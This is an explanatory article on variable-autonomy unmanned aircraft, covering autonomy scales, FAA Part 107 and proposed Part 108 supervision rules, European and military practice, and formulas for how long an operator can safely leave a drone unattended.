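# Variable-autonomy unmanned aircraft and how operators decide how long to leave them unsupervised

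## What variable autonomy means for an unmanned aircraft

An unmanned aircraft flies with no pilot on board. Its own software can handle much of the flying, and a person at a ground station can usually send it commands as well. Variable autonomy is an arrangement in which the share of control held by the aircraft and by the person can change during a flight. The person supervising the aircraft is its operator. (Aviation rules often give that name to the company behind the flight, which is better called the operating company.)

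A flight authorised by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the Gulf of Mexico illustrates the choice an operator faces. According to AIN's *FAA Grants First High-seas BVLOS Waiver to Skyways* (2026), the Texas company Skyways will launch its V2 drone from a Shell site in Gibson, Louisiana. The drone will inspect a pipeline corridor on its way to an offshore platform, where it will make a mock delivery. Skyways puts the V2's range at roughly 450 to 500 miles, so it can fly far beyond the sight of anyone on shore. Little happens for long stretches over open water. If one operator supervises the flight, they can keep watching the map and engine readings, or they can leave more of the flight to the aircraft and spend ten minutes checking the pipeline images that have already come in. The better choice depends on what the aircraft can handle on that stretch and in that weather, which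 the operator can only estimate.

### The nested jobs of flying

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of an unmanned aircraft as three nested loops. The innermost loop, guidance and motion, keeps the aircraft in the air by holding its attitude and speed within aerodynamic limits. The middle loop, navigation, takes the aircraft from waypoint to waypoint, on time and clear of no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, which on the pipeline flight means pointing the camera, judging whether an image shows a leak and deciding whether to turn back for a second look. Alongside all three loops, a person, software or both must monitor the health of the aircraft's systems.

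A failure in an inner control loop disrupts the loops outside it. An aircraft that cannot hold its speed cannot follow a route or photograph a pipe, though it can still fly with a badly aimed camera. Hand-flying takes up most of a person's attention, so Cummings and Mitchell conclude that software must run the innermost loop entirely before one person can control several aircraft. The same reasoning applies to an operator who wants to look away from a single aircraft.

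An unmanned aircraft can have a different level of autonomy in each control loop. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, 12 participants each supervised four military aircraft. Software always did all of the stabilising and some of the navigating, and only the help with mission and payload varied. That help ranged from a text table of scheduled events to software that armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the participant up to 30 seconds to veto each action. The experimenters held the inner loops, stabilising and navigating, constant because earlier studies had assigned one level of automation to the whole aircraft, which made it hard to tell which automated job had relieved the operator.

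### Levels of autonomy and who changes them

An unmanned aircraft's level of autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's input, for a given task at a given time. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a system's nominal level from its instantaneous level, which may vary with conditions during a mission. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) describes variable autonomy as trading or sharing control by switching between levels on demand. A drone whose operator picks a mode before take-off and cannot change it until landing has a level of autonomy but not variable autonomy.

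Systems differ in who may start a change in autonomy level. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) classes them as human-initiative, robot-initiative or mixed-initiative. In a human-initiative system, only the operator may switch levels, although some of these systems suggest a change and leave the decision to the person (*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, 2019). An operator who gives the V2 more freedom over open water is making a human-initiative change. A change would be robot-initiative if the aircraft's software handed navigation back to the operator because its position fix had become unreliable. A mixed-initiative system permits both kinds of change.

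Each of these arrangements has drawbacks. If only the operator can start a change, it has to wait until they notice the need for it, and they may be looking at something else. If the aircraft starts the change, its software has to recognise the difficulty, and the operator may not be ready. If both can start a change, designers also have to decide what happens when the two conflict. Fixed rules are another option. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), which concerns drones that assist emergency responders, includes the design question of whether a person must decide at the time or defined rules can raise and lower the level automatically. A person still makes the judgement behind a rule such as "lower the level near the platform", but makes it before take-off, with less information.

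An aircraft's level of autonomy can also change without anyone choosing to change it. Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy* that a remote pilot who loses the command link can't control the aircraft, so it must be able to fly safely by itself.

### A standard scale

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, has a six-level scale of automation. The scale is part of a method that Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023) set out in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* for assessing automation one function at a time. The regulators prefer the word "automation" and reserve "autonomy" for systems that work with no human intervention, whereas robotics researchers use "autonomy" for the whole range. EU Drone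 Port's summary, *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, illustrates the scale with airspeed control.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example: airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | The person does everything | The pilot moves the throttle, with no airspeed reading |
| 1 | Assisted operation | The machine supplies information | The system shows airspeed and its limits; the pilot moves the throttle |
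| 2 | Task reduction | The person leads and the machine does part of the work | The pilot commands an airspeed; the machine works the throttle |
| 3 | Supervised automation | The machine leads and the person monitors continuously | The machine chooses the airspeed under the pilot's supervision |
| 4 | Manage by exception | The machine leads and alerts the person if something goes wrong | The machine chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it breaches set limits |
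| 5 | Full automation | The machine has the whole task | Nobody expects the pilot to monitor airspeed or intervene |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 frees the operator from having to watch all the time, but they must still be available and able to step in. Sakakeeny and colleagues draw a similar line in their own five-level scale. Under supervisory control, the person intervenes whenever they see fit. One level up, the machine involves the person only when its own logic calls for it, for instance when its self-monitored performance drops below a set value. An operator at level 4 therefore relies on the software's alerts and has no particular reason to look if the software fails to detect its own problems.

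The same name can mean different things on different scales. An older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank, which Cummings and Mitchell used, also has a level that researchers call management by exception. At that level, the software carries out each action unless the person vetoes it, so the person has to keep up with every action. On the JARUS scale, the term describes an operator who may be busy elsewhere until an alert sounds.

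### The objection that levels belong to tasks

Regulators warn that such scales can oversimplify a system whose functions are at different levels of automation. "Ultimately systems aren't automated, rather functions are automated," according to JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024). A drone might detect other aircraft on its own but need a person to approve the manoeuvre that avoids them. The RPAS Panel's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* likewise proposes that any description of automation should name the system, the task and the context.

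Huang and colleagues rate an unmanned system on the complexity of its mission and environment as well as on its independence from people. To show why independence alone is not enough, they give the example of a washing machine, which completes a wash cycle without help but which nobody would regard as highly autonomous.

Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms* (*Vertiflite* magazine), takes the objection further and rejects intermediate levels of autonomy altogether. Newman argues that a machine performs a given task either under supervision or autonomously, depending on the machine, the circumstances and the user's trust. In Newman's words, "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy." A user may trust a drone to make a simple transit unsupervised in good weather, but not to fly in bad weather or perform a complicated task without supervision.

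Newman's point about tasks and circumstances is hard to dispute. It means that the V2's autonomy has to be judged separately for each job on each leg of the route, and a single rating for the aircraft is not enough. The part about intermediate levels is less persuasive. Without them, one loses the difference between an aircraft that waits for approval before every turn and one that turns unless somebody stops it, which directly affects how long the operator can be busy elsewhere. But one consequence of Newman's definition is worth keeping. Newman counts an operation as autonomous when a person could act but is not watching, so an operator who looks away has, in this sense, given the aircraft more autonomy without using the controls.

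### Three meanings of "supervised"

"Supervised" can mean that someone is legally responsible for the flight, that someone is available to respond, or that someone is watching the aircraft now. People often confuse these meanings, and the question of how long to look away makes sense only once they are distinguished.

The operator is legally responsible for the aircraft from take-off to landing, even while working on another screen. JARUS lists responsibility for the safety of an operation as a function that may never be fully autonomous. Being available demands more, because the operator must be able to receive an alert, understand it and act in time to help. An operator who falls asleep at the ground station is still responsible but is no longer available. Looking demands the most, because it takes attention away from other work.

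Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a remote pilot at Flytrex who supervises up to ten delivery drones over Dallas at his busiest and flies none of them. When the wind picked up seconds after one drone took off, he intervened and brought it back safely. He is responsible for all ten and must be able to respond to any of them, but he can hardly give each one his full attention at every moment.

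Someone who must supervise an aircraft throughout its flight, then, can look away only temporarily, and sometimes the law forbids even that. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under the FAA's Part 107 rules, most commercial drones need a waiver unless a pilot or a network of observers keeps them in uninterrupted view. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version of Part 108, the FAA's rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

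### Two errors and what they cost

Where the rules allow a choice, the right level of autonomy depends on the aircraft's competence, meaning its actual ability to perform a stated task to a stated standard in stated conditions. An operator can overestimate or underestimate this competence.

Conlon and colleagues observe that giving a machine more autonomy than it can competently handle can damage it and, in the worst case, end the mission. Their example is a ground robot searching a disaster site, and they tested their methods on ground robots. The consequences are likely to be worse for an aircraft. A confused ground robot can often stop and wait for help, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, and a falling aircraft endangers people who have no part in the mission. Huang and colleagues suggest that the risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do, though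 they postulate this rather than measure it.

The opposite error is needless supervision, which wastes the operator's time. While somebody watches an aircraft that is working well, pipeline images go unreviewed or a second aircraft stays on the ground. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes how software can help reduce this waste. The system starts at a level of autonomy set by testing and adjusts it with experience in service, so that it relies on people less often when it doesn't need them.

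One error can also lead to the other. Conlon and colleagues note that an unexpected failure lowers a supervisor's trust, and that the supervisor may then rely on the robot less, even for tasks it can do. The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A crash prompts an investigation, but needless watching is hard to detect because an uneventful hour looks the same whether or not the watching was prudent. An operator who must answer for crashes will therefore probably lean towards watching too much.

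To avoid both errors, an operator needs to know how long the aircraft can be left alone as well as what it can do. The unattended interval is the time between consecutive operator checks on the aircraft. It is risky because a problem may occur, meaning a situation that the aircraft cannot handle at its current level of autonomy. A headwind that will leave the aircraft short of fuel is a problem if the software cannot plan a new route, but a gust that the V2's autopilot can handle is not. The problem rate is the expected number of problems per flight hour in stated conditions.

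The recovery window is the time between the start of a problem and the point at which nobody can correct it. It must be long enough to cover the rest of the unattended interval, unless an alert cuts that short, plus the takeover time. Takeover time is how long the operator needs to notice the problem, understand it and act after turning their attention back to the aircraft. Robotics researchers also use the term neglect time for how long a vehicle is expected to keep performing acceptably without its operator's attention.

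All of this requires an estimate of the aircraft's competence, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate can come from past flights or from self-assessment, in which the aircraft's software estimates its own competence and reports the result. Such a report is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often flights succeed. When the software reports 90 percent confidence, about nine in ten flights should succeed. If only half do, an operator who believes the figure will leave the aircraft unsupervised for too long. If the software reports 60 percent and nearly every flight succeeds, the operator will spend time watching an aircraft that did not need supervision.

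## What supervision the rules require

The law limits how long operators may leave an aircraft unsupervised, however well they judge its competence. In the United States, small commercial drones generally fly under Part 107 of the FAA's regulations, which requires someone to watch the aircraft throughout the flight. A proposed rule for longer flights, Part 108, would drop that requirement, put more of the burden on the aircraft's design and the company, and limit how many aircraft one person oversees.

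### Part 107 and continuous watching

Part 107 covers civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds at take-off. Each flight must have an operator, called the remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible" for the operation and has the final say over it, according to eCFR's *Part 107*, the government's online text of the rule. The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft well enough to keep it within the rules, and must ensure that it would pose no undue hazard to anyone if they lost control of it for any reason.

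The pilot, the person at the controls (if that is someone else) and any visual observer must be able to see the aircraft for the entire flight, without binoculars or a camera. The rule requires this so that someone knows where the aircraft is and which way it is heading, watches for other traffic, and makes sure that the aircraft is not endangering people or property.

Part 107 has separate requirements for being able to see an aircraft and for watching it. Everyone on the team must be able to see the aircraft, but an observer can do the continuous watching for the others. A pilot with an observer can therefore look down at camera images, as long as the two stay in communication and work together to scan the sky and keep track of the aircraft. For a pilot working alone, the unattended interval is practically zero, whatever the level of autonomy. A drone that plans its own route and lands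 itself needs the same watching as one flown by hand.

Part 107 also forbids anyone from acting as pilot or observer for more than one aircraft at a time. Even a company with very reliable drones needs a pilot for each one in the air, unless the FAA allows otherwise.

### Exceptions agreed before the flight

The FAA can waive both the sight rule and the one-aircraft limit if it finds that the proposed operation would be safe under the waiver's terms. The applicant must describe and justify the operation, and the FAA may add conditions. *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, a lawyer's commentary on the one-aircraft limit published by Rupprecht Law, explains that "swarm" flights are possible with such a waiver. The firm also reproduces the FAA's sample application for flying four identical eight-rotor drones, and reports obtaining waivers for drone light shows and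 crop-dusting.

The list of requirements the FAA can waive does not include the pilot's responsibility for the flight or the need to hold a remote pilot certificate. A waiver may therefore allow an operator to look away from the aircraft, but the operator remains responsible for what happens during that time.

Under Part 107, the FAA can also consider evidence of an aircraft's competence when an operator applies for a waiver. A company might submit test results showing that its drone holds its route and returns safely when the command link fails. The rule doesn't specify how many flight hours or what failure rate would be enough, so the outcome depends on how the FAA judges each case. Once the FAA grants the waiver, its terms are fixed, so an operator can't start supervising a second aircraft because the first is performing unusually well that morning.

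The FAA cannot waive the sight rule for a drone that carries other people's property for payment, so delivery companies that fly out of sight rely on air-carrier certificates and exemptions outside Part 107. *Drone Normalization* (2026), an FAA strategy report, counts seven drone operating companies with certificates under Part 135, one of the agency's sets of rules for commercial air carriers. Each company's approvals determine how many aircraft one of its pilots may supervise. The Flytrex pilot supervises up to ten drones over Dallas, but that figure reflects one company's practice and can't be applied to a different aircraft or busier airspace.

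### The proposed Part 108

Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case work. Pilot Institute, a drone training school, gives the example of a pipeline company that now manages 20 separate waivers for its inspections and might need only one approval under the new rule. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 as "performance-based regulations", which would specify results and leave companies some choice in how to achieve them (FAA, 2025). The public sent in more than a million comments.

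The proposal is not yet law. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still where it had been since 10 July, with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews new regulations. The FAA reopened public comment in January 2026, but only on right of way and on how aircraft broadcast their positions. The staffing provisions may have changed since August 2025, but the public will not know until the final text is published.

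The proposal divides the remote pilot's job between two people. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. A flight coordinator would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) describes the change as moving responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the operating company and its managers.

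Part 107 requires the legally responsible person to be present and able to see the aircraft, and someone on the team to be watching it. Under the proposed Part 108, the supervisor could be legally responsible without handling any flight, while the coordinator was available to respond. The FAA's fact sheet gives no maximum time between the coordinator's checks on an aircraft. The relevant interval is how long the coordinator leaves an aircraft unattended, and the proposal leaves much of that choice to the company and the coordinator.

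Readers of the proposal disagree about when a company would need a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists the supervisor and coordinator positions under a heading about certified operators, the companies doing higher-risk work. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) understands the proposal to require both for each operation. NAAA, the trade association for agricultural aviation, expects every company to need both, including those with the simpler permits for lower-risk flights. A trade commentary, Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, complains of inconsistency, saying that in some scenarios a single supervisor could oversee a whole fleet if the system had passed a validation check or if the company used a coordinator. That reading implies that some highly automated flights could go ahead without a coordinator. A company planning its staffing would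 be safer to assume that it needs one.

### What a flight coordinator could do

A coordinator would have much less direct control than a traditional remote pilot. Coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and would not fly the aircraft directly, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). On a pipeline inspection, a coordinator might tell the drone to return to base or hold its position, but could not take over the throttle. Under the design requirements Pilot Institute describes, the aircraft itself would have to stay stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure.

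The coordinator could intervene in the navigation and mission loops, but only the software would control the innermost loop. Checking more often would therefore help only with problems that a high-level command can fix. For example, if a headwind is draining the battery, a coordinator who notices in time can order an early landing. No such command will help if the drone can no longer hold its attitude, so the designers have to make such failures rare enough before the aircraft flies.

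Coordinators would need five hours' experience with the particular make and model under a qualified person's supervision, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current. Pilot Institute also lists working limits of 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten continuous hours of rest in every 24. These limits protect a coordinator's ability to respond, which matters more when there are long quiet periods between the times a person is needed.

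Five hours is very little time to learn what problems look like. If an aircraft has one problem per 100 flight hours, occurring at random, a trainee has about a 5 percent chance of seeing one during five hours of ordinary flying. The chance would be lower with a more competent aircraft, so the company would have to stage failures or use a simulator if it wanted coordinators to practise responding to them.

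### How many aircraft one person may oversee

Part 108's central requirement, as Nilsson summarises it, is that a company may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, judged by FAA-approved standards. The rule would set no single ratio of aircraft to coordinators. According to Pilot Institute, the manufacturer would have to publish a ratio in the aircraft's manual. The FAA says in its fact sheet that it would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

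The words "and emergency" could matter more than the aircraft's average reliability. If ten drones are flying in the same city, a storm that forces one to turn back may well affect the other nine. If each then needs a new instruction within three minutes and the coordinator takes one minute per aircraft, the coordinator can help only three in time. This limit applies even if the drones have a record of long, uneventful flights. Software that can send all ten home with one command would remove it.

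Separate limits would apply to the size of a company's fleet. Under a permit, the lighter form of approval, a company could fly up to 100 delivery drones or 25 survey drones at once. Summaries disagree on the limit for agricultural drones, which DRONELIFE gives as 25 and Nilsson and Pilot Institute give as 10. These limits cover the whole company, so they don't mean that one coordinator could supervise 100 deliveries.

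Even the number of aircraft per coordinator is only loosely related to how long each aircraft goes unattended. A coordinator who checks ten aircraft in turn, for a minute each, returns to each one every ten minutes. A coordinator with a single aircraft could check it constantly or spend half an hour on other work. A cap on the number of aircraft prevents a company from forcing very long intervals on its staff, but a coordinator can still choose to leave an aircraft unattended for a long time.

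### The dispute over replacing the pilot

The FAA justifies this arrangement by arguing that safety in highly automated flight comes from technology. In the proposal's introduction, quoted by DroneXL (2025), the agency says the industry has come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention". A certificate that tests flying skill would then add little, because the coordinator never flies the aircraft. In its 2026 strategy report, the FAA similarly presents automation as a way to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions".

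Critics object to removing the pilot and to the lack of a common standard for the flight coordinators who would take over. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the remote pilot role and considers the term "flight coordinator" ambiguous. Industry groups cited by DLA Piper warn that the proposal would rule out traditional control by a pilot. In comments to the FAA reported by DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute points out that dispatchers for crewed aircraft need a certificate and 200 hours of training. It fears that companies could give coordinators only minimal in-house training, and proposes that coordinators hold a Part 107 certificate with an added rating for autonomous flights.

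The FAA is right that flying skill matters less when nobody can take the controls. But a coordinator still has to recognise a problem from a screen, decide which aircraft to help first and pick a command that won't make things worse. A standard test could cover those skills without requiring anyone to hand-fly a drone. This would address Pilot Institute's concern better than restoring the old pilot's role.

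### Europe and the United Kingdom

European regulators start from the risk of each operation. A company whose flight falls outside the standard low-risk rules needs an authorisation, and can support its application with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS. The company rates the danger to people on the ground and the chance of meeting other aircraft. These ratings determine the operation's level on a scale from I to VI, and at higher levels the company must provide stronger evidence about the aircraft, the crew and the procedures. It can lower its rating with measures such as a parachute or a route over fewer people. SORA sets no universal ratio of aircraft to pilots, so a company that wants one person to supervise several aircraft must justify the arrangement. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority introduced its own version, UK SORA, in April 2025.

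EU Regulation 2019/947, which the UK inherited when it left the EU, requires the operating company to designate a remote pilot for each flight unless the operation is autonomous, which the regulation defines as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. For autonomous operations, the company must allocate the pilot's duties in some other way. The regulation's definition is narrower than Newman's. Under the regulation, an operator who spends ten minutes on pipeline images while the drone flies itself is still its remote pilot, because they could step in.

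### Military practice

Part 107 applies only to civil aircraft, and armed forces set their own staffing. The US Air Force normally assigns two people, a pilot and a sensor operator, to each MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. A separate crew near the runway has traditionally handled take-off and landing. Much of the work during a mission is in the outermost control loop, where people interpret images and decide about weapons, so a more capable autopilot would not by itself free the pilot or the sensor operator. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it does not specify how often someone must check on a flight.

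### Whether a good record earns a longer interval

Under Part 107, a better estimate of an aircraft's competence does not reduce the supervision required unless the operator has a waiver. Under Part 108, the estimate would matter more, mostly before take-off. A manufacturer with good test data could publish a higher ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and a company could use its flight records to support a proposal for a higher ratio. Neither the FAA's fact sheet nor Nilsson's summary describes a way for an aircraft's self-assessment to raise the permitted ratio during a flight.

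Part 108 would at least produce some of the necessary data. Companies would report each drone's flight hours, unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that took it into an unauthorised area. Dividing the number of these events by the hours flown would give a rough problem rate. That rate would probably understate how often drones need help, because the fact sheet does not list ordinary interventions among the events to report. If a coordinator notices a drone drifting towards a mast and redirects it, the flight may appear uneventful in the data even though the drone could not have managed alone.

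Companies that already fly under waivers want more explicit credit for experience. DLA Piper reports that industry associations asked the FAA for a streamlined path into Part 108 that would recognise proven safety records, partly because the proposal would end new waivers for flying out of sight under Part 107. The request makes sense for a company that keeps the same aircraft on the same routes, but a safety record from open farmland is much weaker evidence about a new route through a town.

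The proposal adjusts its requirements mainly according to how many people are near the aircraft. Pilot Institute lists five categories of population density. In the lowest, the drone stays more than a mile from any group of ten or more people. Within half a mile of a group of 100, the company needs an operating certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight. Within half a mile of 2,500 people, the aircraft must also detect and avoid other aircraft that are not broadcasting their positions. The categories reflect the harm a failure could cause, while competence affects how often failures happen, so a drone with an excellent record would still face the stricter requirements over a crowded district.

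Closer supervision can't always make up for a drone's limitations. The proposal would in some circumstances give drones priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except in the most crowded areas and around airports. Ryan reports that AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, wants every drone flying out of sight to be able to detect such aircraft itself. A distant coordinator may be unable to see these aircraft on the screen, in which case checking on the drone twice as often would not help, though a better sensor might.

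Inspectors can check staffing levels that are fixed in advance, and a company under commercial pressure cannot lower them on a busy afternoon. Fixed levels also avoid relying on self-assessment that might be badly calibrated. However, they waste attention, because a calm day over empty fields gets the same staffing as a difficult one. Staffing based on measured competence would waste less, but an error that overstated competence would reduce supervision when the aircraft needed it.

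A company could get part of the benefit without that risk by using past records to set the maximum number of aircraft and the longest interval between checks, then letting live estimates only tighten those limits. When the software reported falling confidence, a coordinator would check more often or hand some aircraft to a colleague. Overconfident software could not loosen the limits set before take-off, but it could still fail to warn the coordinator that they were too loose for that day.

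## Calculating how long the aircraft can be left

A company that wants to fix the longest interval between checks in advance of take-off can either measure it or calculate it. Robotics researchers have measured such intervals by leaving robots alone for various lengths of time and recording how well they did. Engineers who inspect machinery calculate them from how often a machine fails and how much a late discovery costs. Calculation suits aircraft better because their problems are usually too rare to show up in short trials, but the robot experiments show some mistakes that any calculation has to avoid.

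### Measuring neglect time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, plot a robot's performance against the time since its operator last paid attention to it. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to fall to a chosen minimum acceptable performance. The curve drops almost vertically when the operator lets go of a joystick-controlled robot, whereas it would be flat for a fully autonomous one. The operator has to turn back a little before performance reaches the minimum, because it keeps falling while they work out what the robot is doing.

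To get these curves, the researchers had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the software locked them out of it for a random time, during which they steered a second robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers measured performance as the robot's progress towards its goal, divided by the progress it would have made at top speed along the shortest route. A score of 1 was perfect, and a robot heading the wrong way scored below zero.

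They compared three ways of controlling the robot: a joystick, instructions for one junction at a time, and a list of waypoints. In a moderately complex maze, a robot following waypoints was still performing at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. With the other two methods, performance had fallen to zero or nearly zero.

A trial with a real robot in a condemned building gave a less clear result. Eight people controlled the robot and played Tetris when they were locked out. Performance still fell less under neglect with waypoints, but it was now higher with junction-by-junction instructions while the operator was attending. The robot could not locate itself precisely, so waypoints on the map did not always match the right spots in the building. A neglect time measured in a simulator may therefore be wrong outdoors, even for the same software. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation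 of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes measures of this kind as widely used for automated vehicles, and lists communication delays, the interface and the individual user as other factors that affect the result.

Operators' habits can also distort the measurement. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people run teams of two to eight simulated robots. The average neglect time rose from 22 seconds with two robots to 52 seconds with eight, although the robots' software was the same. Crandall and Cummings counted the time until the operator came back or the robot reached its goal, and people with only two robots tended to come back early. A drone company would have the same problem if it used the average gap between checks in its logs as the safe interval. The gap might be short because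 the operators had nothing else to do, or long because they were overworked.

### What an average hides

A neglect curve is an average over many trials, so a score of 40 percent could mean that every robot was moving at 40 percent of top speed, or that 40 percent of the robots were moving at top speed and the rest were stuck. The difference matters far more for aircraft than for robots in a maze.

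Suppose a drone has 0.02 problems per flight hour, and performs perfectly until the first one and not at all afterwards. If its neglect time is how long its average performance takes to fall to 90 percent, that time is more than five hours. But an operator who will accept only a 1 percent chance of a problem while looking away must check after 30 minutes.

Crandall and colleagues used average performance in their experiments but suggested that a threshold such as being "90% confident that the robot won't fail" could replace it. For the drone above, 90 percent confidence would give the same five hours, so the required confidence must depend on how bad a failure would be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) estimates risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. It notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless while some are catastrophic, a difference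 that an average success rate does not show.

Crandall and Cummings also suspected that their predictions of team performance failed partly because they relied on averages. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme later called neglect time "not rich enough" to predict much of what unmanned vehicles do. Their replacement gives the probability that a vehicle is in each of several states at any given time after its operator last dealt with it. For a pipeline drone, the states might be on course, off course and out of contact, and the operator could look up the chance that it was off course after ten minutes. However, this method needs a lot of data, because observers see dangerous states least often.

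Three simpler rules need at most one number about the aircraft's reliability, its problem rate λ. They assume that problems arrive independently and at a constant rate. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, defends this assumption for machines with many components, whose failures tend to combine into a roughly constant overall rate. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for a drone on a steady cruise.

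### The recovery-window rule

Let g be the recovery window, r the takeover time and T the unattended interval. In the worst case, a problem starts just after a check, so g has to cover the whole of T as well as r. The longest safe interval is therefore

T = g − r.

If an operator has 12 minutes to save a drifting drone (g) and needs 2 minutes to take over (r), a check every 10 minutes (g − r) will catch every such problem in time. This interval does not depend on how often problems occur, so an operator who can check this often does not need to know how reliable the aircraft is. If g is shorter than r, no schedule of checks will help, and the aircraft has to deal with the problem itself.

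With a longer interval, some problems come to light too late. At a constant rate, a problem is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, and the operator can fix only those that start in the last g − r of the interval. The share caught too late is therefore

1 − (g − r)/T.

With a 10-minute margin and checks every 30 minutes, that is two thirds of all problems.

The problem rate matters again when checking every g − r would take too much of the operator's time. The number of problems caught too late per flight hour is λ multiplied by the share above. If the company tolerates at most m of these per hour, and λ is greater than m, the longest interval allowed between checks is (g − r)/(1 − m/λ). Suppose the margin is 10 minutes and the company tolerates one late discovery in 500 flight hours, so m is 0.002.

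| Problem rate per hour | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 10.3 minutes |
| 0.005 | 16.7 minutes |
| 0.0025 | 50 minutes |
| 0.002 or less | No limit |

If the company had assumed 0.08 problems per hour and learns that the drone has only 0.005, the interval lengthens by only about six minutes. Learning that the rate is 0.0025 adds another half hour. Under this rule, a better estimate lengthens the interval much only if it shows that the rate of all problems is only slightly higher than the rate of late discoveries the company can accept.

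Alerts can have a larger effect. If the aircraft reports nine out of ten problems as soon as they start, and each alert leaves enough time to respond, only the unreported problems have to wait for a check. A drone with 0.005 problems per hour then has 0.0005 unreported problems per hour, which is below the company's limit. This result depends on the accuracy of the nine-in-ten figure, which is hard to establish because unreported problems are the hardest to count.

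### The risk-limit rule

An operator may not know the recovery window, or may face many kinds of problem with different windows. They can instead limit the chance that any problem starts while they are looking away. At a constant rate, the chance of no problem during an interval T is e^(−λT). To keep the chance of at least one below p, the interval can be at most

T = −ln(1 − p)/λ.

When p is small, the time the aircraft can be left is approximately p/λ. If λ is 0.02 problems per hour and p is 1 percent, that time is about 30 minutes. A drone with twice as many problems per hour would need a check about every 15 minutes.

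This rule limits the chance that the operator comes back to find a problem, but not the chance that one occurs during the flight. At 0.02 problems per hour, a ten-hour flight has about an 18 percent chance of at least one problem, whether the operator looks every minute or never. Looking shortens a problem, but prevents one only when the operator sees trouble coming and, for example, reroutes the drone around a storm. The rule also treats a problem that becomes irreversible in two minutes the same as one that can wait an hour. The choice of p has to allow for that difference, and often nobody has considered it explicitly.

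### The least-cost rule

A third approach puts a price on the operator's attention. Let c be the cost of one check, including the interruption to other work, and let d be the cost per hour of a problem that nobody has noticed. Checks cost c/T per flight hour. Problems start on average halfway between checks, so each goes unnoticed for T/2, and at λ problems per hour they cost λdT/2. The total is

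c/T + λdT/2.

A longer interval reduces the cost of checking and raises the cost of unnoticed problems. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(λd)).

Military planners faced this trade-off with equipment that spent most of its time on standby. In a RAND Corporation study, *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, Kamins (1960) assumed a constant failure rate and looked for the time between checkouts that gave the most readiness for the money. Leung gives the exact condition for a factory machine that produces nothing between its failure and the next inspection, and gives the square-root formula as an approximation.

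Leung's examples show when the square-root formula is a good approximation. In both, a machine fails about once in 100 days, earns $1,000 a day and costs $5,000 to replace. If an inspection costs $100, the exact interval between inspections is 4.66 days, and the formula gives 4.59. If an inspection costs $90,000, the exact interval is 468 days, but the formula gives only 138. The formula is accurate when a failure between two inspections is unlikely, which should be true of any drone a company is willing to leave unsupervised.

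The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the operator's estimate of λ. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two raises the total cost only about 6 percent above the minimum, and one that is wrong by a factor of four raises it by 25 percent. Under the risk-limit rule, by contrast, an operator who thinks problems are half as frequent as they are doubles the risk in every interval.

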